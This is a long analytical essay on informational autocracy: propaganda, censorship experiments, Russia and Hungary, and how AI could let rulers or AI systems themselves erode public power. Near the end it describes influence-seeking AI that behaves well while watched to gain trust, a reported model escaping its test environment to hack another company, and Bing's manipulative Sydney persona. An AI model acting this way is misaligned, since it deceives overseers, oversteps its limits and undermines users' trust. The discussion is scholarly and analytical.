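These gaps are in the direction the theory predicts, but they are small given its assumption that one group knows the truth and the other does not. Education may be a poor measure of how informed people are, which would make the measured gap smaller than the real one. A printer without a degree, for example, may know more than a dentist about how the government treats newspapers. The gaps might also arise partly because educated people hold the press to a higher standard or feel safer criticising the government to a stranger. The poll covers hardly any overt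 dictatorships, so it can't show whether censorship is better hidden in informational autocracies than under rulers who censor openly.

### The years since 2015

Newer data suggest that repression has been growing again. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses ratings from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a University of Gothenburg project that draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. It reports that between 2015 and 2025, media censorship became substantially worse in 44 countries and political torture in 33. The number of closed autocracies, which hold no multiparty elections for the head of government, rose from 22 in 2019 to 35 in 2025. BTI's *Repression meets resistance*, a review of twenty years of an index of democracy and market economies, also reports that repression under authoritarian rule has kept rising.

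This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier decline, because repression may be rising from a level well below that of the 1970s. Re: Russia reports V-Dem researcher Staffan Lindberg's finding that countries now become autocratic more slowly than in the twentieth century and usually with less violence. But the older data no longer support the claim that dictators are steadily giving up force.

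V-Dem's categories don't separate rule by persuasion from rule by fear. Nord and colleagues classed both Russia and Hungary as electoral autocracies at the end of 2025, although the two regimes worked very differently by then. Electoral autocracies hold multiparty elections, but without enough freedom for them to be fair.

### Russia's turn to force

In 2019, Guriev and Treisman named Putin's Russia as a leading example of informational autocracy, but the political scientist Kathryn Stoner thinks it had been moving away from that model since 2012. Stoner writes in *The Putin Myth* (2023) that Putin's reputation for competence at first had some basis, because the economy grew by about 7% a year in the five years before the 2008 crash. Real incomes shrank between 2009 and 2022. When members of the new middle class protested in 2011 and 2012 against his return to the presidency, the government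 responded with long jail sentences and a law requiring politically active organisations that took money from abroad to register as "foreign agents".

The government also shifted state television's message away from prosperity and towards a hostile West and traditional values, issues on which Putin was closer to most Russians than his liberal opponents were. Persuasion and repression therefore grew together for a decade, much as Gitmez and Sonin's models would suggest.

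Repression then increased sharply. The authorities jailed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in January 2021 and closed Memorial, the country's oldest human rights group, that December. In the months after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, almost all independent media shut down or went into exile. A Moscow city councillor received a seven-year sentence for criticising the invasion.

In Project Syndicate's *Sergei Guriev Says More…*, Guriev dates the decisive change in Russia to 2022. He thinks a growing educated middle class and social media, which Navalny used skilfully, had made the public harder to manage. Putin's approval rating reached about 90% after he annexed Crimea in 2014 but had fallen to 59% by May 2020. Guriev believes Putin invaded Ukraine to repeat the success of 2014, and misjudged both armies because dictators hear too little criticism. When the invasion did not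 bring a quick victory, Putin gave up on persuasion and turned to fear and comprehensive censorship. Guriev sees a parallel in Venezuela, where the more repressive Nicolás Maduro succeeded the charismatic Chávez.

In both accounts, force replaced persuasion that had stopped working, as Guriev and Treisman's early draft predicts. Russia fits the later version of the theory less well. In that version, a growing informed minority eventually leads to democracy, but by Guriev's own account Russia's informed minority was growing while the country moved away from democracy. The theory allows for such a reversal but offers little basis for predicting when it will happen. The war is also a confounding factor, because even governments that were popular beforehand often censor the news and jail critics in wartime.

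Guriev called the reversal a sign of weakness and thought it had shortened the regime's life expectancy. He may still be right, but nearly four years after the invasion, Nord and colleagues listed Russia among the countries that had ended up as stable autocracies.

Opinion polls can't show for certain how secure Putin is. His approval rating was 81% in December 2022, far higher than in 2020, but Stoner warns that frightened people may hide what they think. Their answers to less dangerous questions were more revealing. Between April and November 2022, the share of Russians who thought the army was doing well in Ukraine fell from 68% to 54%.

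### Hungary votes Orbán out

Viktor Orbán governed Hungary for sixteen years without mass repression. Guriev and Treisman describe how his government withheld state advertising from critical radio stations, which left the stations vulnerable to takeover by government allies. On 12 April 2026, Orbán lost a parliamentary election to Péter Magyar and conceded that night. A study by Political Capital, a Hungarian research institute, reports that Magyar's party, Tisza, won 55.8% of the domestic party-list vote and 141 of the 199 seats. Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its ally took 36.3% and 52 seats.

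Hungary's economy had barely grown since 2022, and inflation had been the highest in the European Union. Kelemen (2026), in *How Hungary Escaped Electoral Autocracy*, argues that many voters had long known about corruption but tolerated it while their own lives improved. The European Union contributed to the slowdown when it began suspending payments to Hungary in late 2022 over corruption and breaches of the rule of law.

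Magyar had belonged to the ruling camp until two years before the election. Zimelis (2026) argues in *Beating Orbán from the Inside* that every authoritarian project is structurally vulnerable to insiders who turn against it. In the theory's terms, a member of the informed minority had stopped accepting the rewards for staying silent, and others followed. Shortly before the vote, a former police captain described on camera how the domestic intelligence service had tried to recruit moles in Tisza. Magyar's inside knowledge also let him warn voters about smear campaigns before they started, which Political Capital thinks made the smears less credible.

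Fidesz campaigned mainly on the claim that Magyar would drag Hungary into the war in Ukraine. A similar message had worked in 2022, when more than half of voters believed that the opposition would send Hungarian men to the front. This time Political Capital found that 62% of Hungarians did not believe that Ukraine and the West were plotting to pull the country into the fighting, although 78% of government supporters did.

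AI-made videos did not make the message succeed. One, which had about 1.5 million views on two Fidesz Facebook pages, showed a girl waiting for her father to come home from the war, and then his capture and execution. In Political Capital's survey, 73% of social media users had seen manipulative AI-made political content. It misled more than a third of them, and another 52% were unsure whether it was real. But 90% of respondents considered such methods unacceptable in politics.

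The videos fooled many people but apparently did not win Fidesz many new voters. Nobody compared viewers with similar people who had not seen the videos, so the videos may have persuaded some voters while driving others away. Tisza supporters were more likely than average to have seen this material, and 88% of them said they had.

Orbán's media system had also weakened somewhat. He controlled most of Hungary's media but had come to depend on two foreign companies, Meta and Google, which stopped accepting political advertising in the European Union in autumn 2025 in response to new transparency rules. In the first nine months of that year, Fidesz and its allies had spent €9.2 million on these platforms, 87% of all such spending in Hungary. They found ways around the ban, but Political Capital thinks these did not make up for the loss.

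Fidesz's leaders may have believed their own propaganda. Polling institutes close to the government kept reporting large leads for the party, and Political Capital argues that the leadership trusted these polls and saw no need to change course. After the party lost, a Fidesz politician admitted, "We deceived ourselves". Politicians who have just lost may find it easier to admit this than to admit that voters disliked them, but the account resembles Guriev's explanation of why Putin misjudged Ukraine. Wintrobe argued that repression keeps rulers from learning what people think, and in Hungary propaganda seems to have had the same effect with very little repression.

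### Was control of information overrated?

Before the election, Guriev and Treisman wrote that informational autocrats are vulnerable to downturns, because people who lose their jobs or take wage cuts are hard to convince that all is well. All three things that can set off a revolt in their model happened in Hungary within a few years: living standards fell, propaganda stopped convincing people, and criticism got through. So the case fits the model well but can't show which cause mattered most.

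Some observers think the media system never mattered as much as its critics believed. Teczár (2026), in *Why were Russian disinformation, government propaganda and AI-generated campaigning ineffective*, interviewed two of the country's leading experts, who disagreed about this. Ágnes Urbán, who directs a media monitoring group, began to reconsider her views before the vote because of a podcast's argument that economic data can predict election results and that propaganda does little to change them. The predictions proved accurate, and she now thinks researchers paid too much attention to the people propaganda convinced and too little to those, especially the young, who became politically active because it angered them. The Elephant's *Viktor Orbán’s election loss shows the limits of his propaganda machine* (2026) likewise concludes that it is easy to overstate information control.

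Péter Krekó, who directs Political Capital, disagreed. He pointed to the false beliefs that voters held in 2022 and said that propaganda lost its "magic" after a scandal in 2024. The president, an Orbán ally, had pardoned a man convicted of helping to cover up child sexual abuse. Fidesz had presented itself as the protector of children, so the pardon damaged its credibility on other subjects too.

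A third explanation is that many Hungarians already disliked the government but thought they were alone. *How Péter Magyar Defeated Viktor Orbán* (Ésik, 2026) describes villages where local party bosses controlled jobs and people discussed politics only with those closest to them. When Tisza signs appeared in ordinary windows, people saw that their neighbours felt the same. By June 2025, 42% of people expected Tisza to win and 38% expected Fidesz to. This fits the models in which propaganda works by making a regime look unbeatable. It also suggests that fear played a larger part in rural Hungary than the label "informational autocracy" implies.

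The election results only partly support Ésik's further argument that Orbán kept most of his voters but newly mobilised citizens outvoted them. According to *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a briefing by the advocacy group D-Hub, Fidesz fell from 54.13% of the vote in 2022 to 36.7%, while turnout rose by 9.4 points to 79%. Ignoring invalid ballots, its support fell from about 38% of eligible voters to 29%, a net loss of nearly a quarter. New voters mattered a great deal, but many people who had believed Orbán in 2022, or at least supported him, no longer did.

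The evidence suggests that propaganda helped Orbán most while living standards were rising and the opposition was divided, but could not make up for four bad years once voters had a credible alternative. A ruler who delivers moderate growth may not reach that limit for a long time. People can notice rising prices without help from journalists, but they may never notice courts gradually losing their independence.

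Voters could have changed their minds about Orbán and still been unable to undo what he had built. He had designed the electoral rules to favour the largest party, expecting it to be his own. Those rules turned Tisza's 55.8% of the vote into 71% of the seats, enough to amend the constitution and replace the institutions he had set up to keep his party in power. With a smaller majority, Magyar could have taken office but been unable to change much of the old system. The same rules now leave few checks on Magyar, and D-Hub asks whether his party will reform them.

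Fülöp and Teczár (2026), in *Orbán’s Hungary defeat shows disinformation is not a political magic trick*, warn against judging the power of disinformation by who wins an election. A media system that gained Orbán ten points could have decided an earlier election and still left him far behind in 2026. Field experiments on media are a better way to measure such a system's effect.

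## Field studies of propaganda, censorship and inconvenience

In 1999, about three-quarters of Russians could receive NTV, the only national television channel independent of the government. In *Media and Political Persuasion* (2011), Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya compared the results of the 1999 parliamentary election in areas that had the signal and similar areas that did not. They estimated that NTV reduced the vote share of the government's party by 8.9 percentage points, raised the main opposition parties' combined share by 6.3 points, and lowered turnout by 3.8 points. People who watched NTV were also more likely to vote for the opposition than non-viewers who had reported the same voting intentions a month earlier.

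The effect may have been so large because the government's party, Unity, was only a few months old and few voters had any loyalty to it. NTV was far from neutral, since its owner favoured Unity's rivals. The study therefore measures the effect of one channel opposing the government while the others support it, not the effect of impartial news. Access to the signal was not random, so some unmeasured difference between the areas might explain part of the result.

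### What Peru's intelligence chief paid

In the 1990s, Vladimiro Montesinos, the secret-police chief who ran Peru in President Alberto Fujimori's name, bribed judges, politicians and media owners. He made them sign contracts and receipts and had the negotiations videotaped. In *How to Subvert Democracy*, McMillan and Zoido use these records to calculate that he paid the owner of a television channel about 100 times what he paid a judge or a politician. He paid one channel five times as much as all the opposition politicians he bribed combined. McMillan and Zoido conclude that the news media were the strongest check on the government's power.

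Bribes depend on bargaining power as well as value. A politician who asked for too much could be undercut by a colleague, whereas each large channel could expose the government by itself, as in Besley and Prat's model. The sizes of the bribes also show only what Montesinos believed television could do to him. But he knew more than most people about what threatened the government, and he was spending real money. His judgment looks sound in hindsight. In September 2000 a cable news channel he had not bought broadcast a tape of him bribing a congressman, and Fujimori's government fell about two months later.

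### Independent news can help a ruler

More recent experiments suggest that reading independent news outlets doesn't necessarily make people more critical of the government. In *The Effects of Independent Media Under Self-Censorship*, Rahmani (2026) reports a November 2023 experiment that gave randomly chosen residents of Dar es Salaam, Tanzania's largest city, a free month on an app carrying 31 newspapers, while other participants received a farming trade publication. About half of those with the free subscription used it, and three-quarters of their downloads were of independent newspapers. They learned more about current events than the comparison group, but they also became more favourable to the government's handling of recent floods and to its electoral reforms, which the opposition had dismissed as window-dressing.

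The likely reason is that the newspapers were censoring themselves. The government had suspended one of them, *The Citizen*, for a week in 2019, and a board member told Rahmani that the paper decided to "compromise our integrity so we can live to fight another day". Before the suspension it had published more negative than positive articles about the regime, and afterwards the balance reversed. The shift in opinion came mainly from people who usually got their news online, where coverage of the regime was much harsher than in the newspapers.

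Only 116 people completed Rahmani's study, which measured support for the regime with two questions asked by phone, so the result needs to be replicated. It fits the theory of informational autocracy, in which a ruler gains more when a critic softens than when the critic disappears. Readers discount a government newspaper, but may believe an independent one whose staff have been frightened into leaving things out.

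The effect of independent news also depends on its audience. Before Russia's 2016 parliamentary election, Enikolopov and other colleagues promoted TV Rain, an independent channel that normally charged people to watch online. According to the University of Bremen's *New working paper on the effect of independent media in an autocracy*, they had the paywall lifted in 15 randomly selected cities three weeks before the vote and paid for advertising there. *Polarize and Rule* (Enikolopov 2025) reports that the channel reduced support for the regime among people who relied on traditional media, but polarised those who got their news from social media.

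Some short messages can still move votes in an election that the government dominates. During Türkiye's 2023 election, researchers gave people in some neighbourhoods information about the state of democracy and media freedom. Acemoglu, Aksoy and colleagues, in *Misperceptions and Demand for Democracy under Authoritarianism*, found that the opposition's vote share rose by 0.8 percentage points in those neighbourhoods, with the gain coming from people who had been likely to vote for the governing coalition. This is less than a tenth of the estimated effect of NTV, which is unsurprising because the campaign was brief and people watch a national channel every day.

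People can also be wrong about autocracy when nobody is hiding anything from them. In *Where the Grass Seems Greener*, Acemoglu, Ajzenman and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,377 people in Argentina, a democracy with free media, during the 2023 presidential election. Nearly half (47%) thought economies did better under right-wing populists, although research finds the opposite. When a randomly chosen group read about these findings, their expectations of such governments fell slightly, by 0.16 standard deviations, and their support fell by 0.15. Support for Javier Milei, whom many saw as a right-wing populist, fell by 3 points, but this could easily be due to chance.

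In a follow-up survey about Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship in Chile, academic research and newspapers changed people's beliefs, while social media posts barely did. People who had just read something that contradicted their views became less willing to receive more information. These survey experiments measured people's answers after researchers gave them a message to read, which most of them might never have looked for in ordinary life.

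### A free way past the censors

In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) ran a field experiment to test whether people look at censored information when they can. They recruited 1,807 students at two Beijing universities in November 2015 and set aside the 331 who already used tools to get past the Great Firewall, which blocks many foreign websites in China. They gave a random two-thirds of the others a free 18-month subscription to one of the best such tools, which normally cost $25 a month. It took less than a minute to set up and worked on phones and computers.

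Only 55% of the students who received the tool and nothing else ever activated it. Ignored messages from the researchers don't explain this, since 86% of students who won a free account with a Chinese video service activated it within a week. Those who used the tool went to Google, YouTube and Facebook, and spent almost no time on blocked news sites.

Chen and Yang also tried to interest about two-thirds of the students in foreign news. For two months they sent newsletters describing blocked news sites and explaining that these often covered sensitive events differently. Students with the tool hardly responded. For the next two months the researchers sent four quizzes, each worth $2.50, whose answers students could find in a couple of minutes on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition. The students started reading, continued after the payments stopped, and read much more in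 weeks with a lot of news that Chinese media had not covered. At the end of the study, 23% of them paid to keep the tool.

By April 2017 their opinions had also changed. The table compares these students with others who had not been reading foreign news, either because they had no tool or because they had received it without encouragement.

| Measure | Other students | Students with the tool and encouragement |
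|---|---|---|
| forecast of China's economic growth in 2017 | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| trust in the central government, from 0 to 10 | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| plan to apply to graduate school abroad | 21% | 35% |

They could answer about one more of every seven questions on recent censored events, and no fewer on events that Chinese media had reported. They were no more likely to say they had joined protests, so what they learned made them more willing to leave the country but not to confront its government.

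Chen and Yang estimate that, on a typical question, active use of the tool changed the minds of about 45% of the students who did not already hold the more critical view. The equivalent figures they cite are 3% to 8% for Fox News in the United States and 65% for opposition messages on Russian television in the NTV study. Media seem to change more minds where people have heard little from the other side. As an exception, Chen and Yang cite research by Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller, which found that East Germans who could watch West German television became more supportive of their own regime.

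Changed beliefs were not always more accurate. The researchers paid students for good forecasts of where the Shanghai stock index would end 2017. Students who had begun reading foreign news guessed about 3,046 on average, while those who had relied on censored news guessed about 3,364. The index closed at 3,307, so the second group came closer. One year of a volatile index proves little about either group, but the result is a reason not to assume that foreign news simply replaced false beliefs with true ones.

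### Why so few students looked

Fear doesn't seem to explain the lack of interest. A few dollars would not persuade a frightened student to read banned news. The students also knew that the tool logged their browsing, and most still used it to visit pornographic sites, although they might reasonably expect more trouble over politics than over pornography.

Inconvenience can't be the whole explanation either, because the experiment had removed nearly all of it. Chen and Yang think the students underestimated what they were missing. More than 99% knew that China censors the internet, but many thought foreign news would add little to what they already read. Such a belief can persist because people who never read a source don't find out that it is worth reading. Telling students in newsletters that the coverage was different had little effect, but reading it for a few weeks did change their minds.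 Chen and Yang can't exclude the simpler possibility that the students just formed a habit.

The news also didn't spread far by word of mouth. A student who knew about a censored event had only about a 12% chance of passing it on to a roommate without access. Chen and Yang used a quiz question about the Panama Papers, a 2016 leak of documents about offshore companies, to simulate what would happen if every student had the tool. In the simulation, free access alone raised the share of students who could answer by 3 percentage points. Adding the encouragement raised it by another 30 points, to 98%.

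The simulation assumes that the government would not react, though it surely would. The participants were mostly from one elite university, and about a quarter dropped out before the final survey, though at similar rates in each group. People with less education might care less about foreign news, or learn more from it. Rahmani's participants in Tanzania read political news as soon as it was free, but they came from a list of people who had used or shown interest in a newspaper app. A government may therefore be able to create low demand under some conditions, but people who live under censorship don't always have it.

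### Fear, friction and flooding

The political scientist Margaret Roberts divides censorship into three methods. Fear means threatening to punish people who spread or read something. Friction means making information take more time or money to reach, for example by slowing down a website. Flooding means publishing so much other material that people don't come across the information. In an interview with Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Roberts explained that friction and flooding work because internet users are mostly impatient, so a slight difference in effort can have a large effect on what they read. When Chen and Yang began their study, tools for getting past the Great Firewall were free or cost up to $25 a month, and no law explicitly regulated them, yet only about 3% of Chinese internet users regularly bought one.

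The evidence of flooding is unusually direct. King, Pan and Roberts (2017) analysed leaked emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in south-eastern China. The emails contained more than 43,000 social media posts by government workers posing as ordinary users. Almost none of the posts argued with critics. Most praised the country or its revolutionary heroes, and they came in bursts, often when protests seemed likely. Extrapolating from this one district, King and colleagues estimated that the government produced about 448 million such posts a year nationwide. They concluded that it wanted to change the subject rather than win arguments. The emails don't show how many readers the posts distracted.

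Obvious censorship can backfire. When some of Chen and Yang's students realised in April 2016 that the government had blocked *The Economist* over its coverage of China's leaders, they spent significantly more time reading it. Even people with no interest in politics may react if a ban disrupts their habits. On 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked the photo-sharing service Instagram. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, Hobbs and Roberts (2017) tracked how Instagram users responded by counting posts tagged with a location in mainland China.

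About 53% of them kept using Instagram, which now required a virtual private network (VPN), a service that routes traffic through a computer abroad. One VPN app rose overnight from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China to the sixth. The VPN also gave users access to all other blocked sites. New Twitter sign-ups from China rose by more than 600% that day. Nearly 80% of the accounts these new users first followed belonged to entertainers or athletes, but within a day or so the new users were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as established users. Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages also jumped, including the pages on the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown and the list of websites blocked in China.

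The Instagram block was not a randomised experiment, so the protests could have caused some of this interest. But the protests had begun three days earlier without a similar rise in Twitter use, and Twitter use in Hong Kong did not jump when the block began. Almost half of the users disappeared from Instagram after the block, which was presumably part of what the government wanted. But the block also led several million others, by Hobbs and Roberts's rough estimate, to acquire a way around censorship in general.

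Hobbs and Roberts expect this to happen when a ban is sudden, what it removes has no good substitute, and people are unlikely to be punished for evading it. The Chinese government had treated Google differently. After a dispute in 2010, it slowed Google's services for years before blocking them completely in 2014. This may have given users time to gradually switch to Chinese alternatives without having a reason to install a VPN.

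Small costs that people hardly notice can work where a visible ban backfires, but a government with enough technical control may be able to use both. FREE Policy Briefs' *Towards a Russian Internet?* describes how Russia tried to block the messaging app Telegram in 2018, disrupted many unrelated services and failed to keep people off it. The government has since made internet providers install equipment that lets it filter traffic centrally, and most Russians now can't open Telegram without a workaround. It has also restricted VPNs. The restrictions arrived gradually and affected people differently, which the brief argues makes a collective response harder.

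### What carries over to AI

A person who gets most of his news from an AI assistant has much in common with the Beijing students. He could open other sources within a minute, but he has little reason to if he thinks they would add nothing. He would probably notice and look elsewhere if the assistant started refusing to discuss an election, but he might not if it gave slightly vaguer answers about one party's record. The Beijing experiment is also somewhat encouraging, because four small payments were enough to start a habit of reading another source that lasted a year after the payments ended.

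The sizes of these effects can't be carried over to AI assistants. NTV broadcast the same programme to everyone, so its rivals, its viewers and later researchers could all check what it had said. An assistant answers each person privately and may answer the next one differently, which makes a slant harder for anyone else to detect. An assistant can also reply to a sceptical user, which television couldn't do, and experiments with AI persuaders measure how much difference that makes. However, users can also ask an assistant what it has left out, or put the same question to a competitor's assistant, if they think to do so. Viewers of a Russian news programme in 1999 couldn't ask it what it had left out.

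## Three ways AI could bring about a similar loss

An informational autocrat needs a television station and people who will run it and keep quiet about what they know. AI could change this in three ways. Whoever controls AI assistants could slant what the assistants tell users, while employing fewer people who know the truth. An AI system with its own aims could gain influence by giving advice that people come to trust. Or companies and governments could replace people with AI simply because it works better, until nobody in power has much reason to care what people want. These dangers could occur together, but they have different causes, and the theory of informational autocracy explains some much better than others.

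### A controller who needs fewer people

Dictators depend on police officers, censors, analysts and bureaucrats, any of whom may steal, lie, leak or conspire. The most capable are often the most dangerous, since a general who can win a war can also lead a coup. Many dictators therefore prefer loyal but mediocre subordinates, and govern badly as a result. In October 2026, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security technologist Bruce Schneier argued in *Foreign Affairs* that AI could free dictators from this trade-off. Gunitsky's *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026) summarises the two ways they say AI could do this, by helping dictators watch their subordinates more closely and by replacing those subordinates.

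If much of the population gets its news and advice from a few AI assistants, a government could tilt their answers slightly on subjects that affect its reputation, either directly or through a company that wants its favour. It could also use AI to monitor the officials, journalists and analysts who might contradict those answers, so that fewer of them dare to. If it then gave their work to AI, fewer people would know anything worth leaking. The public would hear nothing alarming and go on supporting the government.

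Some governments have tried parts of this. A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement or nepotism. Gunitsky thinks it was probably too effective, because local governments began to withdraw it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored.

Replacement of people by AI has gone less far. In March 2022, Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at Russia's Channel One, ran onto the set of the evening news with a sign against the war. In October 2024, Margarita Simonyan, who heads the state network RT, said that a growing number of its presenters were AI-generated. She was pleased that they need no salary and that the police won't search their homes. Such presenters also won't protest on air as Ovsyannikova did. In 2025 Russia's digital development minister said that AI could replace half of the country's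 officials, and in 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. Ministers like to promise modernisation, so these announcements are better evidence of what governments want than of what they can do.

Replacing officials with software matters even if the officials are not especially brave. A clerk who notices that health money is missing can take a copy of the file to a newspaper, but software that processes the same payments won't unless somebody designed it to. Nagawa (2026) argues in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that officials who leak, delay and refuse to cooperate have long protected democracies too. In April 2026 the US government disclosed 3,611 active or planned uses of AI, 70% more than in the Biden administration's last list, according to an article by Nathan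 Sanders and Schneier in Schneier's *Essays* (2026). The total doesn't show how many officials AI has replaced, or whether any of them would have spoken up.

Gunitsky and Schneier doubt that dictators can carry the plan through, because engineers have to build, maintain and retrain the systems. They call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who once auctioned the empire. The ruler can't judge the engineers' work, so they could decide which threats he hears about, or hold back a warning for a few hours during a coup. The Russian government seems to know that it needs such people. When IT specialists began leaving the country after the invasion of Ukraine, it offered tech workers deferments from conscription and subsidised their mortgages.

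Most autocracies will also have to rent their best AI from abroad. The American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate the Emirates' flagship data centre. In June 2026 a US export order barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut the models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month.

All this limits what a dictator can do, but it doesn't give power back to the public. When the Praetorian Guard abandoned Nero for a rival, Romans had no more say than before.

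### What AI does to a ruler's odds

The example from Guriev and Treisman's model shows roughly how much these changes would be worth. The ruler has 4 units of money. His odds of surviving a good year are 4 divided by 12.5, which is the combined cost of propaganda that is certain to convince (10) and silencing the informed minority (2.5).

| What changes | Cost of convincing the public | Cost of silence | Ruler's odds |
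|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 10 | 2.5 | 0.32 |
| propaganda costs half as much | 5 | 2.5 | 0.53 |
| the informed minority halves | 10 | 1.25 | 0.36 |
| both | 5 | 1.25 | 0.64 |
| propaganda costs half as much, but the informed minority triples | 5 | 7.5 | 0.32 |

Halving the cost of propaganda doesn't double his odds, because critics ask for larger bribes when the public would otherwise believe him. His total spending on bribes rises from 0.8 to 1.33, which is a third of his money.

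Shrinking the informed minority helps him less here because their silence was already cheap. It also helps only if the number of groups stays the same, for example if every newspaper and ministry loses half its staff. If AI instead replaced half the groups entirely, each remaining group would be twice as likely to be the one the public hears, and his odds would stay at 0.32. Similarly, if a single team of engineers replaced ten groups of officials, with a tenth as many people in total, the total cost of silence would stay the same and each engineer could charge ten times as much.

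Cheap propaganda can also stop working if people know how cheap it is. In the earlier example, a citizen who saw mediocre living standards and a clean record could be 81% sure that her ruler was competent. AI propaganda would raise the number of incompetent rulers who look the same as the 200 competent ones from 48 to 80. Her confidence should then fall to 71%, though she would still support him.

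But if competent rulers had a bad year only 10% of the time, rather than 40%, only 50 of them would have mediocre living standards and a clean record. Her confidence that the ruler was competent would fall from 51% to 38%, while a replacement picked at random would have a 50% chance of being competent. Unless a revolt would be very damaging, she would no longer put up with mediocre living standards, and the incompetent ruler would lose his job because his propaganda had improved.

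This protection depends on people adjusting their trust to the new technology. Kulveit and colleagues note that societies took decades to learn about spam, online radicalisation and social media addiction, and expect people to need time again to develop "cultural antibodies". A ruler may therefore gain most from AI propaganda in its first years, while citizens still judge a polished record as they did before AI.

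AI may also make more people well informed. In *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, Feldstein (2026) grants that AI has become a crucial tool of repression, but argues that it also helps people organise and that autocrats now find it far harder to hide corruption. In *Reclaiming AI for the Public Good*, Schneier (2026) lists further uses that could strengthen democracy, such as helping legislators write laws without relying on lobbyists. He thinks the balance depends mostly on the economic system around the technology.

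In the example, if the cost of propaganda halved, the informed minority would have to triple to offset the change. A minority ten times as large to begin with would have to grow by only 20%.

### An AI system with aims of its own

The worry about controllers assumes that AI does what its controller wants. The second half of Christiano's *What failure looks like* considers AI that doesn't. Developers train AI systems by rewarding behaviour that scores well, but a system could score well for different reasons. It might aim to do its job, or it might have another aim that requires influence, and do its job well because that is how to gain influence while people are watching. Christiano worried that training could produce many such influence-seeking systems, since a wide range of aims would lead to the same good behaviour. In a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he compared them to the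 "greedy" patterns that arise in competitive economies and natural ecosystems.

Suppose a finance minister has an AI adviser whose forecasts have been excellent for three years. She lets it draft budgets, then shortlist candidates for senior posts. Later it recommends ending a contract with outside auditors, who are slow and expensive and have found nothing wrong. She agrees. An honest adviser might well have recommended the same thing, so nobody can tell from the advice whether the AI is honest. If many ministries and companies do this, they may come to depend on systems they can no longer check. Christiano thought this could end in a sudden breakdown, in which many systems stop cooperating at about the same time.

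There is evidence for parts of this story. Barath Raghavan and Schneier, also in Schneier's *Essays*, describe how an unreleased OpenAI model left its isolated test environment in July 2026 and broke into another company while taking a hacking test. An AI system can therefore pursue a goal in ways its makers tried to prevent. But the model was working on a task that OpenAI had given it, and it used hacking rather than persuasion. Nobody has shown an AI system building trust over years to use it later, and such a system would be hard to recognise.

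An AI personality can also spread without any plan. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes behaved as a character called Sydney, who was emotionally volatile and at times manipulative. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that even models from other companies would slip into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. They consider the harm small, and companies now usually modify their models to prevent it. Sydney was easy to notice and correct because it was so strange. If most users found a personality pleasant, it might spread in the same way, and they would have less reason to complain.

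### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario with no villain. They ask why economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. Part of the answer is that people vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy. The larger part, they think, is that these systems can't run without people. This dependence is easy to overlook because we have never seen a society without it.

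In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. People can buy coffee because others are paid to grow, ship and brew it. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do more complicated ones. If AI can do those too, companies that insist on human staff and approval will lose to competitors that don't.

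The change can begin before AI can do the work, because a student who expects AI to take over translation has little reason to train as a translator. It may also look beneficial at first. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise for a while, then collapse before automation is complete.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions, though people may be richer than ever through shares or government payments. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. They think this could plausibly end in human extinction.

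Governments similarly depend on their citizens. They educated people and gave them political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, willing taxpayers and motivated soldiers. Even a totalitarian ruler needs human police, who may refuse to shoot. Kulveit and colleagues cite states funded mainly by oil revenue as evidence that when a government needs less from its citizens, it has less reason to listen to them. A state funded mainly by taxes from AI companies and equipped with automated police would need its citizens even less.

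Culture has always depended on people to hold and spread ideas, so an ideology that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep such an ideology in circulation regardless of the harm it did to people.

People could come to depend on AI largely because it is convenient, without anyone having to persuade them that this is a good idea. Human patience and affection are scarce, and AI companions can supply something like them at any hour. As more of social life passes through AI, staying out becomes harder, and people may eventually need an assistant to take part in some of it, much as they need a lawyer in court.

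Kulveit and colleagues argue that having the state tax AI companies and share the money would move the problem rather than solve it, because citizens living on state payments would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. If voters also asked the state to protect their culture from AI, the government would gain a say over what they read. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend is not enough.

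### Critics and replies

The economist Tyler Cowen called this one of the smarter arguments he had seen but was "very far from convinced". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes and answers his objections in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. Cowen asks when humans were ever in control. Mowshowitz replies that human preferences collectively shaped events, even though no single body was in control, because institutions that failed people badly enough broke down and people replaced them.

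Cowen also notes that a lone individual has almost no bargaining power against a society united against him, yet societies rarely unite like this. He sees no reason to expect AI systems to do so either, and thinks checks and balances are more likely. Mowshowitz answers that the argument depends on AI systems competing, not colluding, and that checks and balances among them might not help humans, just as those among humans have never done much for monkeys.

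Mowshowitz describes the paper's claims correctly, but he adds an assumption he thinks it should have stated, that people will increasingly let AI systems act without an owner directing them. This assumption matters a lot because if people own the AI systems and courts keep enforcing property rights, people still have income and a say in how it is spent. Kulveit and colleagues mention one historical reason to doubt that ownership would protect people's power. England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. That is a good example of relative disempowerment, though many aristocrats stayed comfortable for generations.

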